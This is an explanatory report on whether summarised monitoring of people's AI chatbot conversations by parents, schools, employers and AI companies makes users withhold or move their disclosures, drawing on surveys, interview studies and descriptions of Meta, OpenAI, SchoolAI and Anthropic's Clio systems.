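# Does monitoring AI conversations by summary make people hide things?

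## What monitoring by summary is and what counts as hiding

Monitoring by summary means giving someone a machine-written account of another person's conversation with an AI system instead of the conversation itself. The term also covers conversations between people that an AI system records and writes up, as happens in many doctors' offices. This saves anyone from having to read hundreds of pages of chat and leaves the person being monitored some privacy. The worry is that people who know about the account will start choosing their words more carefully or talk somewhere else.

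Suppose a 15-year-old asks Meta AI, the chatbot inside Instagram, how to make up with a friend after a quarrel. Later that evening she asks it about hurting herself. Her mother supervises the account, and at the weekend she opens the tab that shows what her daughter has been asking about. She sees "Health and Wellbeing", and when she taps it, she sees the category "mental health" but no further detail. These labels are real. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes a list of subjects from the past seven days, including those on which the chatbot declined to answer.

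The mother has learned something true, but she still can't tell whether her daughter was in danger or had asked about exam nerves. The quarrel that began the evening may be listed under another label that she would overlook.

The daughter in this case is the *monitored person*, whose conversations are reported to someone else. Her mother is the *observer*, who receives the report. The *transcript* is the full text of the chat. A *summary* is any machine-written account shorter than the transcript, and can range from a few words to a page of prose. The mother saw a *topic report*, the coarsest kind of summary, which lists the subjects discussed but not what anyone said about them.

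She might also receive an *alert*, a message sent only when a system judges that a conversation shows danger. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced such alerts for chats that suggest suicide or self-harm. A human reviewer checks each chat the software flags, and the company sends the alert when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. So the mother always gets a summary, which contains little information, but almost never gets an alert. When no alert comes, she can't know whether there was no danger or the system missed it.

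Families are only one setting. In schools, Khan Academy gives teachers a summary of the topics a student discussed with its tutor Khanmigo, along with the full chat history and an email when the moderation system flags a conversation. At work, *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that the organisation, not the worker, controls the infrastructure on which assistants run. An employer could therefore read or summarise what staff type. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* describes ambient AI scribes, which clinics use to listen to consultations and draft notes for clinicians to check. AI companies also monitor the use of their own products. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has described a system that summarises conversations, then summarises the summaries, and sends the worrying cases to human reviewers.

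These settings differ, so a finding from one may not apply to another. Unlike a parent, a doctor heard the conversation that the software summarized. A company reviewer is a stranger to the person in the report. Some summaries don't cover individuals at all. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations from many users, so that the analyst sees patterns of use rather than individual people. A teenager has less reason to fear that tool than a weekly list with her name on it.

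### Disclosure and concealment

*Disclosure* means voluntarily telling the observer or the AI system something. A person can disclose to one and not the other, as the daughter did that evening when she told the chatbot a good deal and her mother nothing. *Solicitation* means that the observer asks questions to learn what the monitored person does, as the mother would have done if she had asked her daughter how the week went.

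*Concealment* means acting so that the observer does not learn something. Research on families suggests that it is distinct from disclosure, not just a low level of it. Baudat, Mantzouranis and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents?*, distinguish between disclosing, keeping secrets, and lying, which adds false information. Keeping a secret and lying both take a conscious decision to hide something, unlike simply not mentioning it. In their example, a teenager both discloses and conceals when she tells her parents that she went to a party where her friends drank but leaves out that she drank too. Earlier studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which survey answers vary together, also found that disclosure and secrecy are separate.

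If students talk to teachers more after a school introduces summaries, that doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding less. They may be telling teachers about the things that are easy to discuss and hiding the hard ones more carefully.

People can hide things from a summary in two ways. In *withholding*, the person stays in the monitored conversation but says less, or says it less plainly. The 15-year-old asks about "feeling low", or says she is asking for a friend. In *displacement*, she takes the conversation to an account, a product or a person that nobody monitors.

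When people withhold something, the conversation still takes place where the chatbot can offer a helpline, and a good system may still pick up the hint. Displacement takes the conversation out of reach of both the topic report and the alert, and whether that is bad depends on where it goes. An aunt may be a better listener than any chatbot, but another app with fewer safeguards may be much worse. An observer who looks only at the monitored account can't tell these cases apart, because both show up as fewer worrying messages.

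A person may also give up the activity, which fits neither term. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers could take recommendations from an AI system. When the experiment made their use of it observable, they relied on it less, and their performance suffered. These workers were using less AI, not hiding their use of it. A teenager who stops asking anyone a particular question would likewise leave a clean report, and a study that counts every missing message as concealment will wrongly count her as hiding something.

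Hiding something also always means hiding it from someone. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how people use AI in their jobs, found workers who hid their use from managers and evaluators but discussed it openly with colleagues. One had never told their employer that a piece of exploratory work had taken only 16 minutes. It would be odd to call such a person secretive in general. Judging whether someone is hiding something therefore requires identifying what a particular observer fails to learn and what the person did to cause that.

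### Keeping something private is not hiding it

Philosophers have never agreed on one meaning of privacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, though control over information about oneself is among the most influential definitions. The philosopher Sissela Bok makes a distinction that is useful here. In a passage quoted in the notes *bok privacy*, she defines secrecy as intentional concealment and privacy as "the condition of being protected from unwanted access by others". Keeping a secret from someone means intentionally blocking information from reaching that person, according to a definition Lee quotes in *Bok*. Psychologists define secrecy in much the same way, and *Secretive and close?* cites a definition of it as an intention to conceal information from one or more people.

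A person is hiding something if they act to stop the observer from seeing it. For example, someone who keeps a diary in a drawer is keeping it private, but if they move it to a new drawer after a parent finds it, they are hiding it.

Much of what parents don't know is private in this sense. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums, all about young people's use of AI companions. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. Their explanation is that venting to a chatbot about a fight with a friend leaves no trace outside the chat, and inside it looks like any other conversation. By contrast, a parent can notice hours of late-night use from the corridor, and sexual messages stand out in the log. The posts don't come from matched parents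 and children, and what people write about is only a rough guide to what they know. Still, the results suggest how a parent could miss a quarrel that nobody tried to hide.

Monitoring can turn privacy into concealment. Before her mother turned on supervision, the daughter didn't have to do anything to keep her question private. Once she knows that her mother gets a list of her topics, leaving something out becomes a decision, and the same silence counts as concealment. Some increase in concealment is therefore almost inevitable after monitoring begins, and it needn't mean that the person has become less honest.

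The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a 1983 ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that people who can't tell what others know about them may lose the freedom to plan and decide for themselves. Summaries add to this uncertainty, because someone who knows that her transcript will be read can predict what the reader will see, while someone whose conversation will be summarized has to guess what the summary will say. A summary might make her less careful than a transcript would, because it leaves out details, or more careful, because it could focus on one stray remark.

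### Compared with what?

Whether summaries make people hide things depends on what they are compared with. The two obvious baselines are no monitoring, where the observer learns only what the person chooses to tell and what is visible from outside, and full transcripts, where the observer can read every word. Summaries can increase hiding compared with no monitoring and still reduce it compared with transcripts.

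Suppose ten things worry a student over a term. With no monitoring, he types all ten into a chatbot and tells his teacher about two. If she reads transcripts, he types only four. If she reads summaries, he types eight, and the summaries mention three. Assume that the worries she reads about include the two he would have told her anyway. With summaries, he keeps two worries out of the chat that he would have typed with no monitoring, but he types four more than he would with transcripts. His teacher learns of three worries, compared with two under no monitoring and four from transcripts. A monitoring scheme can therefore reduce hiding without increasing what the teacher knows, or increase what she knows without reducing hiding.

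Both baselines reflect views that people actually hold. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked how they would want to be informed. Twenty wanted alerts, 13 wanted to be able to review the full transcript, and eight wanted summaries; many wanted more than one. The researchers did not ask any children. The experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) leaned the other way, and worried that constant parental oversight would undermine the openness that makes such a companion useful.

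*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a university study, comes closest to comparing the options side by side. It addresses the problem that instructors see nothing of students' chats with AI. The researchers reject sharing raw logs because, they argue, no instructor has time to read them and students who feel watched may stop asking questions. In their prototype, one AI system tutors the student and another writes a short account of each session, including the kinds of question asked and any signs of over-reliance. They filled it with 230 sessions from an introductory programming class, under pseudonyms, and showed it to six instructors and eight students.

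The students were comfortable with it, averaging 4.25 on a five-point scale. One commented that they were happy for teachers to see which concepts had come up, so long as the details stayed out. Another wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to remain private, which is a claim to privacy in Bok's sense, not a plan to deceive anyone. A third warned that using the summaries to catch plagiarism would set students against teachers and make students less willing to use the AI tools.

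That is encouraging for summaries compared with transcripts, but the evidence is thin because it comes from eight people saying how they felt about a prototype in a three-hour workshop. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe changes in behaviour or any chilling effect on asking for help. Nobody in the study had to decide what to type knowing that a real instructor would read the summary.

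### Two ways of not finding out

Suppose the mother never learns about the self-harm question. Either her daughter never asked it in a monitored conversation, or she did and the summary left it out. The mother can't tell which happened, because the report contains nothing alarming in either case.

Doctors reported both reticence by patients and omission by the software in a study of clinics, *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used AI note-takers, and watched five of them at work. Seven described a constraint on what patients will say with the software present, which the researchers call conditional patient disclosure. Fourteen described notes that left out what was only implicit in the room, such as when someone pointed to a part of the body without naming it. These figures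 count doctors who raised a theme, not visits, and no patient gave an account. They can't show that omission by the software is twice as common as reticence, especially since a doctor is better placed to notice a gap in the note than something the patient never mentioned. The doctor had also heard the conversation and could restore what the note missed, whereas a parent reading a topic report has no memory of the conversation to check it against.

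Better software can repair only what the summary lost. *Faithfulness* is the share of a summary's statements that the conversation supports, and *coverage* is the share of the conversation's important facts that the summary contains. An important fact that the summary leaves out is an *omission*. Improving these two measures of quality won't recover a question that the daughter took to another app. Changing the terms of monitoring, such as who reads the report and what they may do with it, might bring that question back.

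The two remedies can conflict. A fuller summary omits less, but it is also closer to a transcript, and if transcripts make people careful, a full enough summary will too. So it makes sense to look first at what people say and where they say it, starting with what they kept to themselves before anyone was monitoring, and then at how much of it reaches the observer.

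## What people already keep private before anyone monitors

Before blaming monitoring for hiding, an observer has to know how much people were already keeping to themselves. Suppose a school starts sending teachers summaries of students' chats in September, and a survey in June finds that six in ten of the students who ask the chatbot about their feelings have told nobody that they do so. Researchers find roughly the same share among young Americans in general, so the school might have got the same figure without the summaries.

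### Whom young people tell

In November 2025, a team led by the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 19.2% said they had turned to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among those who had, 63.3% had told no one about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

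These last three figures come from only about 184 people, so the 63% could be off by seven points in either direction by chance alone. Only 58% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who didn't may be more private than those who did. About two-fifths of the 184 were 18 or over, and few parents supervise accounts at that age. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference by age in who had told someone, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

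The researchers asked whether people had disclosed using a chatbot, not what they had said to it. A girl who told her mother "I asked ChatGPT about it" would count as having disclosed her use, even if she never explained what "it" was. A boy who told nobody may never have had a reason to bring it up, so we don't know how many of the 63% who hadn't disclosed their use were hiding it.

It is also hard to say whether 63% is high, because McBain and colleagues know of no comparable study of how many young people keep ordinary counselling from their parents. They point to a government survey in which parents and teenagers largely agreed about whether the teenager had received medical care, which suggests that parents know more about conventional treatment. That would make sense, since a parent often books the appointment.

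People may not tell their therapists about their chatbot use either. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for that purpose. Of the 42 who were in therapy or had been, 35 had not told their therapist. But half of the 42 had already finished therapy, and some of them may have had no therapist to tell by the time they started using chatbots.

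Children seem somewhat more willing to speak up when the chatbot has done something wrong. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. A third of these children had told a trusted adult, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to say. The ages and the question differ from RAND's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Children may find this easier to bring up because they can complain about a chatbot without admitting to being unhappy.

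Estimates of how many young people confide in chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. When Common Sense Media asked about "discussing feelings or personal problems", the figure was 37% of the children who use AI, or about 32% of all children surveyed. A quarrel with a friend is a personal problem, but few teenagers would call a question about it a request for emotional support. To find out whether summaries have reduced such conversations, a school would therefore need to ask the same question before and after introducing them.

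### What parents notice

Many parents don't know whether their child uses a chatbot. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*). So at least 13% of the teenagers used chatbots without their parent saying so, and the share is higher if some of the parents who said yes were wrong.

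Most of this can be explained without secrecy. About three in ten parents said they weren't sure, and roughly four in ten had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Parents who have never discussed chatbots can be unaware of their teenager's use even if the teenager is hiding nothing.

Teenagers who confide in a chatbot have a reason to keep quiet, however. In McClain and colleagues' survey, about eight in ten parents were happy for their teenager to use one to look things up, and roughly six in ten accepted help with schoolwork. Only 18% accepted emotional support or advice, the only use listed that a majority opposed. The daughter who asked Meta AI about hurting herself would have had both her feelings and her use of a chatbot to confess to her mother.

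Berkane and colleagues, whose comparison of Reddit posts came up earlier, describe in more detail what parents miss. They began with 3.2 million posts published between January 2023 and July 2026 on two forums for teenagers and six for parents. After discarding deleted posts, duplicates and bare links, they searched the remaining 1.5 million for the names of chatbots and for words such as "AI" and "bot", which left 10,780. A language model then kept the 1,628 posts that named a companion app or described someone using AI for company, venting, roleplay or therapy.

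To check the model's choices, two people labelled 200 posts by hand and settled their disagreements. Their labels matched the model's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.) The researchers also drew up 20 codes for uses, risks, benefits and parents' responses, starting from categories in earlier research and revising them as they read. A second language model applied the codes to every post. The rows that matter most here are these:

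| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts (1,489) | Parents' posts (139) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice, as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual chat, as a use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |

The coding was more reliable for some rows than for others. On 100 posts that the researchers had set aside for testing, the model agreed well with the human coders about sexual content as a risk (kappa 0.85), but only moderately about emotional support as a benefit (0.57), so the 27% is rough. The gap between teenagers and parents is more reliable, because the same model coded both sets of posts with the same instructions. Its mistakes could produce a gap that size only if they differed a good deal between the two sets. The parents' 5% is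 only seven posts, but allowing for chance, the true share would still be somewhere between 2% and 10%, well below the teenagers' figure.

The rows on sexual content and dependence fit Berkane and colleagues' explanation that parents write about what they can notice, and so do the products each group named. Parents and teenagers mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often, but parents mentioned companion apps in 24% of their posts and teenagers in 49% of theirs. A parent may well use ChatGPT at work but has little reason to come across Character.AI before finding it on a child's phone.

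The table also suggests another explanation. Parents mentioned emotional support or advice as a *use* in 19% of their posts, so many of them knew about it, but they rarely said it helped. People tend to post on parenting forums when something has gone wrong, and few would post just to say that a chatbot had made their child feel better. Some parents were reacting to news stories rather than to their own child, and others were writing about much younger children. So the gap probably reflects both what parents can't see and what they don't think is worth posting about, and nobody can separate the two without data from matched families.

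If visibility explains even part of the gap, a topic report would have a larger effect than it seems to. Parents can mistake venting for ordinary chat, but not when the report gives it a label such as "mental health". The report would then reveal the use that teenagers most often describe and that parents are least willing to accept.

Some of the Reddit posts also come from families where monitoring had already begun. In 37% of the parents' posts, the parent described some form of supervision, usually reading chat logs, and one knew that a daughter was deleting her chats. Much of the confiding also happened in apps that a given report wouldn't cover. Of the 996 teenagers' posts that named a product, 619 named Character.AI, 279 named ChatGPT, and only one named Meta AI, the chatbot whose topics the mother sees. A quiet report would look the same whether her daughter had moved her worries to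 another app, which would be displacement, or had always taken them there.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22 about their experiences with chatbots. The interviewers deliberately included many LGBTQ+ participants and young people of colour, so the group doesn't represent young people in general. But the interviews give reasons, which the surveys mostly lack.

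Some participants believed the chatbot would not judge them or use what they said against them. A young woman who found it hard to trust others was comfortable telling AI "literally anything" because it isn't a person who could use it against her. Another participant said, "You can just delete a ChatGPT log, or it's just exclusive to you." Hopelab points out that this is too optimistic, since companies can suffer data breaches and have their own uses for what people type.

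A summary sent to a parent breaks the promise of privacy much more directly than a data breach would. A mother who reads that her daughter asked about self-harm can take away the phone, ring the school or bring up the question at dinner. The daughter may have confided in the AI because the conversation was private, and the summary removes that privacy.

An observer therefore can't assume that summaries will capture everything people now tell a chatbot. Of 100 young people like those in the RAND survey who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, about 16 have told a trusted adult. A school might hope to learn about the other 84 from summaries. But in Bernaerts and colleagues' small group of Belgian students, a third gave anonymity as a reason for using chatbots. If a third of the 84 stopped confiding once the summaries began, the school could learn about only 56 of them, and the other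 28 would lose whatever help they were getting. That third is a guess based on the Belgian students, since nobody has measured how many people would stop.

Some findings support a lower guess. Hopelab's participants also liked getting an answer at four in the morning, not burdening their friends, and receiving more practical advice than their parents gave. These benefits remain when someone else reads a summary. In the Belgian study, constant availability was the most common reason, at 63%, and people who come to a chatbot for that reason may keep coming.

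Young people don't need to believe that nobody can see what they write in order to confide in a chatbot. Common Sense Media found that 71% of children thought, correctly, that chatbots might use what people tell them for training. Many confide anyway. Perhaps a distant company bothers them less than a parent who can ground them. If so, a weekly digest for the family would reduce candour more than a review by the company's staff. The interviews don't show whether this is true, because they explored why people confide, not what would make them stop.

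### What workers keep from employers

Adults at work often keep quiet about using AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 57% said they had either avoided revealing that they used AI or presented its output as their own. In a survey of over 1,000 American workers for the software company WalkMe, 48.8% had hidden their AI use to avoid being judged (Fortune, 2025).

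Atlassian, another software company, found more openness, with roughly three in four American knowledge workers open with their manager and peers about using AI. These results can all be true, since a worker may talk freely about AI most days and still have passed off one AI-written report as her own. An Atlassian experiment shows why she might. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague who had disclosed using AI for a prominent project, even when the work was identical.

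Some people who don't mention their AI use aren't trying to deceive anyone. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and found that the most common practice was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed clients could usually spot it, and one took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure they could tell, and wanted freelancers to tell them without being asked. Other workers hide their AI use deliberately. One interviewee in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) kept quiet around older colleagues because "it's just best not to agitate them".

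These figures come from surveys about whether people admit to using AI, so they apply poorly to summaries of what staff type. An employer that summarises conversations with the company's assistant learns at once who uses it. The employer would still need to know how often people had been asking about things they wouldn't raise with a manager, such as a mistake or a plan to leave, which the surveys don't measure. Most employees in the Melbourne study also used free public tools, which summaries of the company's own assistant would miss.

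Baselines also change quickly, some rising and others falling. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* that the share of workers in WalkMe's surveys who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. Among young people, the share who had asked chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% between RAND's two surveys, though the wording changed slightly. A company that began monitoring between the WalkMe surveys could have credited monitoring with making staff more honest. A school that began between the RAND surveys could have seen more students confiding in chatbots and concluded that summaries deterred nobody. To rule out these mistakes, each would have needed to track similar, unmonitored people over the same months.

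## What the observer can be shown

How much of this private use an observer uncovers depends partly on the kind of report they get. Companies now offer everything from a count of minutes to the full text. Each kind would give the 15-year-old's mother a different picture of the evening when her daughter asked about the quarrel and about self-harm:

| Report | What the mother learns | What her daughter can still keep private |
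|---|---|---|
| Usage time | Her daughter spent 50 minutes on Instagram | Whether she used the chatbot at all |
| Topic report | Something came up about relationships, and something about health | Both questions and both answers |
| Alert | A conversation suggested a risk of self-harm | The quarrel, and the words she used |
| Short recap | She fell out with a friend and later asked about self-harm | Her exact words, and whatever the software left out |
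| Transcript | Everything she typed, and every reply | Only what she didn't type |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing. The order is only approximate because an alert reveals more than a topic report when it arrives, but almost nothing in the weeks without one.

### Time and topics

According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents who supervise an account can see how long their teenager spends on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. The count covers the whole app, so an hour of watching videos looks the same as an hour of confiding in Meta AI. That may be enough for a parent worried about lost sleep, and a teenager has no reason to hold back what she writes if nobody reports it.

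The topic report adds the subjects of a teenager's questions, which Meta sorts into 16 topics, from Academics to Vehicles. Parents see up to ten topics at a time, and the teenager can see the same list. Each topic has sub-topics, and Meta lists all of them whichever one the teenager asked about. Health and Well-being, for example, covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. So when the mother tapped on that topic and found "mental health", she learned less than she thought, because the same words would have appeared if her daughter had asked about a sprained ankle. A parent who doesn't know this could question a child about drugs when the child had only asked about an injury.

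But the vagueness also protects the teenager. If one label covers both sprains and despair, her parent can't tell which she asked about, so she has less reason to take the question elsewhere. She may have more reason to do so when the chatbot won't answer. Meta AI doesn't discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. It refers them to sources of help, but the topic still appears on the parent's list, so a girl who asks about an eating disorder gives up a little privacy for a referral.

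Some conversations never reach the list. Meta explains that messages such as "hey, whatsup?" are too short to categorise, and "can't do this anymore" might be too short as well. Each app's list also covers only that app, as Meta said when it launched the feature in April 2026. Meta extended the reports to its separate Meta AI app that October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Before then, a teenager could have kept a question out of the topic report by asking Meta's chatbot in that app instead.

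The best argument for topic reports is that they give parents a reason to ask. Meta and the Cyberbullying Research Center wrote questions for parents, including "I noticed you've been looking into [topic] lately." Meta also suggests that parents look at the list of topics with their teenager instead of alone. The teenager then decides how much to say, and the parent can't contradict the answer, because a topic like "Health and Well-being" fits almost any answer.

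### Alerts

OpenAI offers parents alerts but no regular report on topics. *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then switch features off and set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work, but can't read any conversations. Either of them can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

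OpenAI's software looks for a teenager's messages that suggest serious self-harm or concern acts of violence. A small team of trained reviewers then judges whether the teenager is in acute distress, or whether OpenAI should act against the account. If the reviewers see signs of serious self-harm, or if OpenAI bans the account over violence, the parent receives a text, an email or a push notification. The alert describes what the system detected and, for self-harm, includes links to help. OpenAI added the alerts about violence in July 2026 and updated *Introducing parental controls* (2025) to say that these alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

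Under these rules, the daughter can ask about a quarrel or a crush without her mother hearing about it, and in an ordinary week her mother has nothing to read or interpret. In exchange, a stranger at OpenAI may read a conversation that her mother can't, which some teenagers may prefer. The mother depends entirely on the software and the reviewers, so their misses and false alarms need separate testing.

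Meta first sent these alerts to parents who supervise Instagram accounts. In October 2026, Bell (2026) reported another kind of alert, for searches on Facebook, in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*. Meta alerts parents only when a teenager searches repeatedly, so a single search out of curiosity stays private. Meta is also working on ways to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk of suicide, which would add an observer that neither the parent nor the teenager chose.

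### Recaps and transcripts

A recap suits someone with many people to follow. A teacher with 120 pupils can read a line or two about each, but not 120 conversations. SchoolAI, an American company, sells schools a chatbot for pupils and a dashboard for staff. In *Mission Control*, the company advertises AI-generated summaries of what pupils are asking, how they are reasoning and where they are stuck. One sample card describes a pupil called Declan as frustrated.

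Declan may never have typed that he was frustrated. A recap can contain a judgement that appears nowhere in the transcript, so even a pupil who chooses his words carefully can't be sure how the software will describe his mood. A recap is therefore not always less intrusive than the full text, and some pupils might prefer a teacher to read what they actually wrote.

In SchoolAI's product, teachers can read transcripts as well as summaries, so pupils don't have to wonder which a teacher will see. SchoolAI also sends real-time alerts to staff, and the school district chooses who receives which alerts. Pupils can also use an assistant outside school hours, and the district again sets the rules for alerts and reports. A pupil writing at ten at night would have to think about his teacher, whoever receives the alerts, and the school leaders who can look across classrooms.

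If pupils know all this, the dashboard may make them as careful as transcripts would. The recap saves the teacher time, but it gives the pupil no extra privacy if the teacher can open the transcript whenever the recap looks interesting. SchoolAI promises that "No student conversation happens outside district oversight", which can only be true of conversations on SchoolAI, since a pupil with a phone can use another chatbot.

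Keeping transcripts available still helps, because an observer can use them to check whether a summary is right and to get context that short reports lack. One parent interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues wanted the whole exchange because "it would say more about where my child is coming from".

Something similar exists for adults who use AI in their work. In October 2024, Anthropic let Claude operate a computer, which customers could use for tasks such as market research and automating office processes. The company needed to find customers who were using it for fraud or spam. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how its staff do this with a written report on each user that links to the original conversations. Anthropic uses this method to check its customers, but an employer could use it to check its staff. Employees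 would have more to fear from a manager who can hold back a promotion than customers do from an Anthropic reviewer who can close an account.

### How software makes a summary

Software usually has to select conversations, extract information from each, condense it, remove identifying details, group the results and deliver them to the observer, and each step loses information. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two such systems, the one for computer use and the older *Clio*, which looks for patterns across many users.

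The first step is to select which conversations to summarize, and any left out can't appear in the later steps. Clio usually starts from a random sample of conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic instead had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, and ran Clio on those. A family's topic report is also selective, since it covers one week in one app.

The software then extracts the attributes of each conversation that its designers want to know about, which Clio's developers call facets. Some, such as the number of messages, need only counting. For others, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what task the user wanted done. The model records only what the questions cover, and Clio's developers warn that it may misread slang or miss sarcasm. If the daughter writes "lol I could just die", the software might file it as a crisis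 when she is only embarrassed about lunch, or as a joke when she means it.

Condensing removes most of the text. In the system for computer use, one exchange can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), along with screenshots. Claude reduces this to a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted, what happened, and details such as the language used. A summary of the daughter's conversation may well include that she asked about self-harm, but probably not that she typed the question, changed the subject twice and then came back to it. A parent might find that hesitation more worrying than the question itself.

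Clio removes identifying details in four stages. It instructs a model to leave out private information when summarising each conversation, and again when describing a group of them. It then discards any group with too few users or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private details. Clio's developers interpret "private" broadly, so a description shouldn't identify even a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They acknowledge that some details could still get past every stage, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such systems.

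A report to a parent can't be anonymous in this way, since the mother knows whose account it is. At most, the software could keep other people anonymous, such as the friend in the quarrel. That would benefit the friend, who never agreed to be monitored, although the mother could probably guess who it was.

To group conversations, Clio turns each short description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the descriptions into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help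 with writing a dark comedy.

Rare conversations are the most likely to be obscured at this stage. Clio may put them in the wrong group, put them under a title too broad to mention them, or drop their group because it is too small. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small. A single teenager in danger would therefore not appear in Clio's output, which is how its privacy protections are supposed to work. Clio's developers say it can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that something isn't happening.

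The system for computer use groups conversations by person instead. Sumers and colleagues explain why with the example of a click farm, which cheats advertisers by generating fake clicks. A single request to click a button might be an innocent website test, and the fraud only becomes apparent across many such requests. So the software gives Claude hundreds of short summaries from one user, and Claude writes an overall report on the kinds of use and their possible harms. This step can reveal something that no single transcript contains. A teenager's five mild questions about sleep, food and loneliness could worry a parent more as a pattern than any of them would alone. The pattern could also worry the teenager more, since she can decide what to put in one message but can't easily see what a month of messages reveals.

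In the last step, Clio delivers its results to analysts, who usually browse an anonymous map of the groups. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, however, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. So a user can't tell from the name "Clio" whether the software is producing an anonymous survey or a report about a particular person. Its developers said they described it publicly partly because people might find such a system invasive.

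The report from the system for computer use includes references to typical conversations. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read those conversations and a random sample of the others. The random sample is useful because the software chose the references and could have chosen badly. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as to the original text, so it evidently doesn't consider a summary harmless just because it is short. A teacher with SchoolAI's dashboard could check the originals in the same way, but may not have time.

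Automated summaries cost little. Clio's developers put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. If a school's 1,000 pupils each had ten conversations a week, a similar analysis would cost about $5 a week at 2024 prices, though fuller recaps would cost more. Automated summaries remove the privacy people had when observers lacked the time to read everything, so their privacy now depends entirely on what the observer or the company chooses not to look at.

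### What parents ask for

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents, who asked for alerts most often, then transcripts, then summaries. Of the eight who wanted summaries, four wanted a summary of the conversations, four wanted a summary of the child's questions, and one mentioned a daily recap (some gave more than one answer). One of the 24 wanted to be present whenever the child used the chatbot.

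Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often and leaned towards alerts. Some expected to reduce detailed monitoring as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. Parents' wishes depended more on the child's age and personality than on what the child had asked in a given example. The age pattern is plausible, but only four parents were speaking about a child aged 6 to 8, and only six about one aged 16 to 18.

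The interview design may also have made alerts more popular. The researchers had a language model invent exchanges between children and a chatbot, and asked four other parents to rate how realistic and worrying these were. They kept 12 that seemed realistic but divided the raters on how dangerous they were. In one, a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In another, a child told the chatbot "I love you." If a parent wasn't at all concerned by an exchange, the interviewer moved on without asking how they would want to hear about it. So parents described the reports they wanted for exchanges that had just worried them, when it is natural to want an alert. They might have answered differently about a week of ordinary conversations about homework and film plots.

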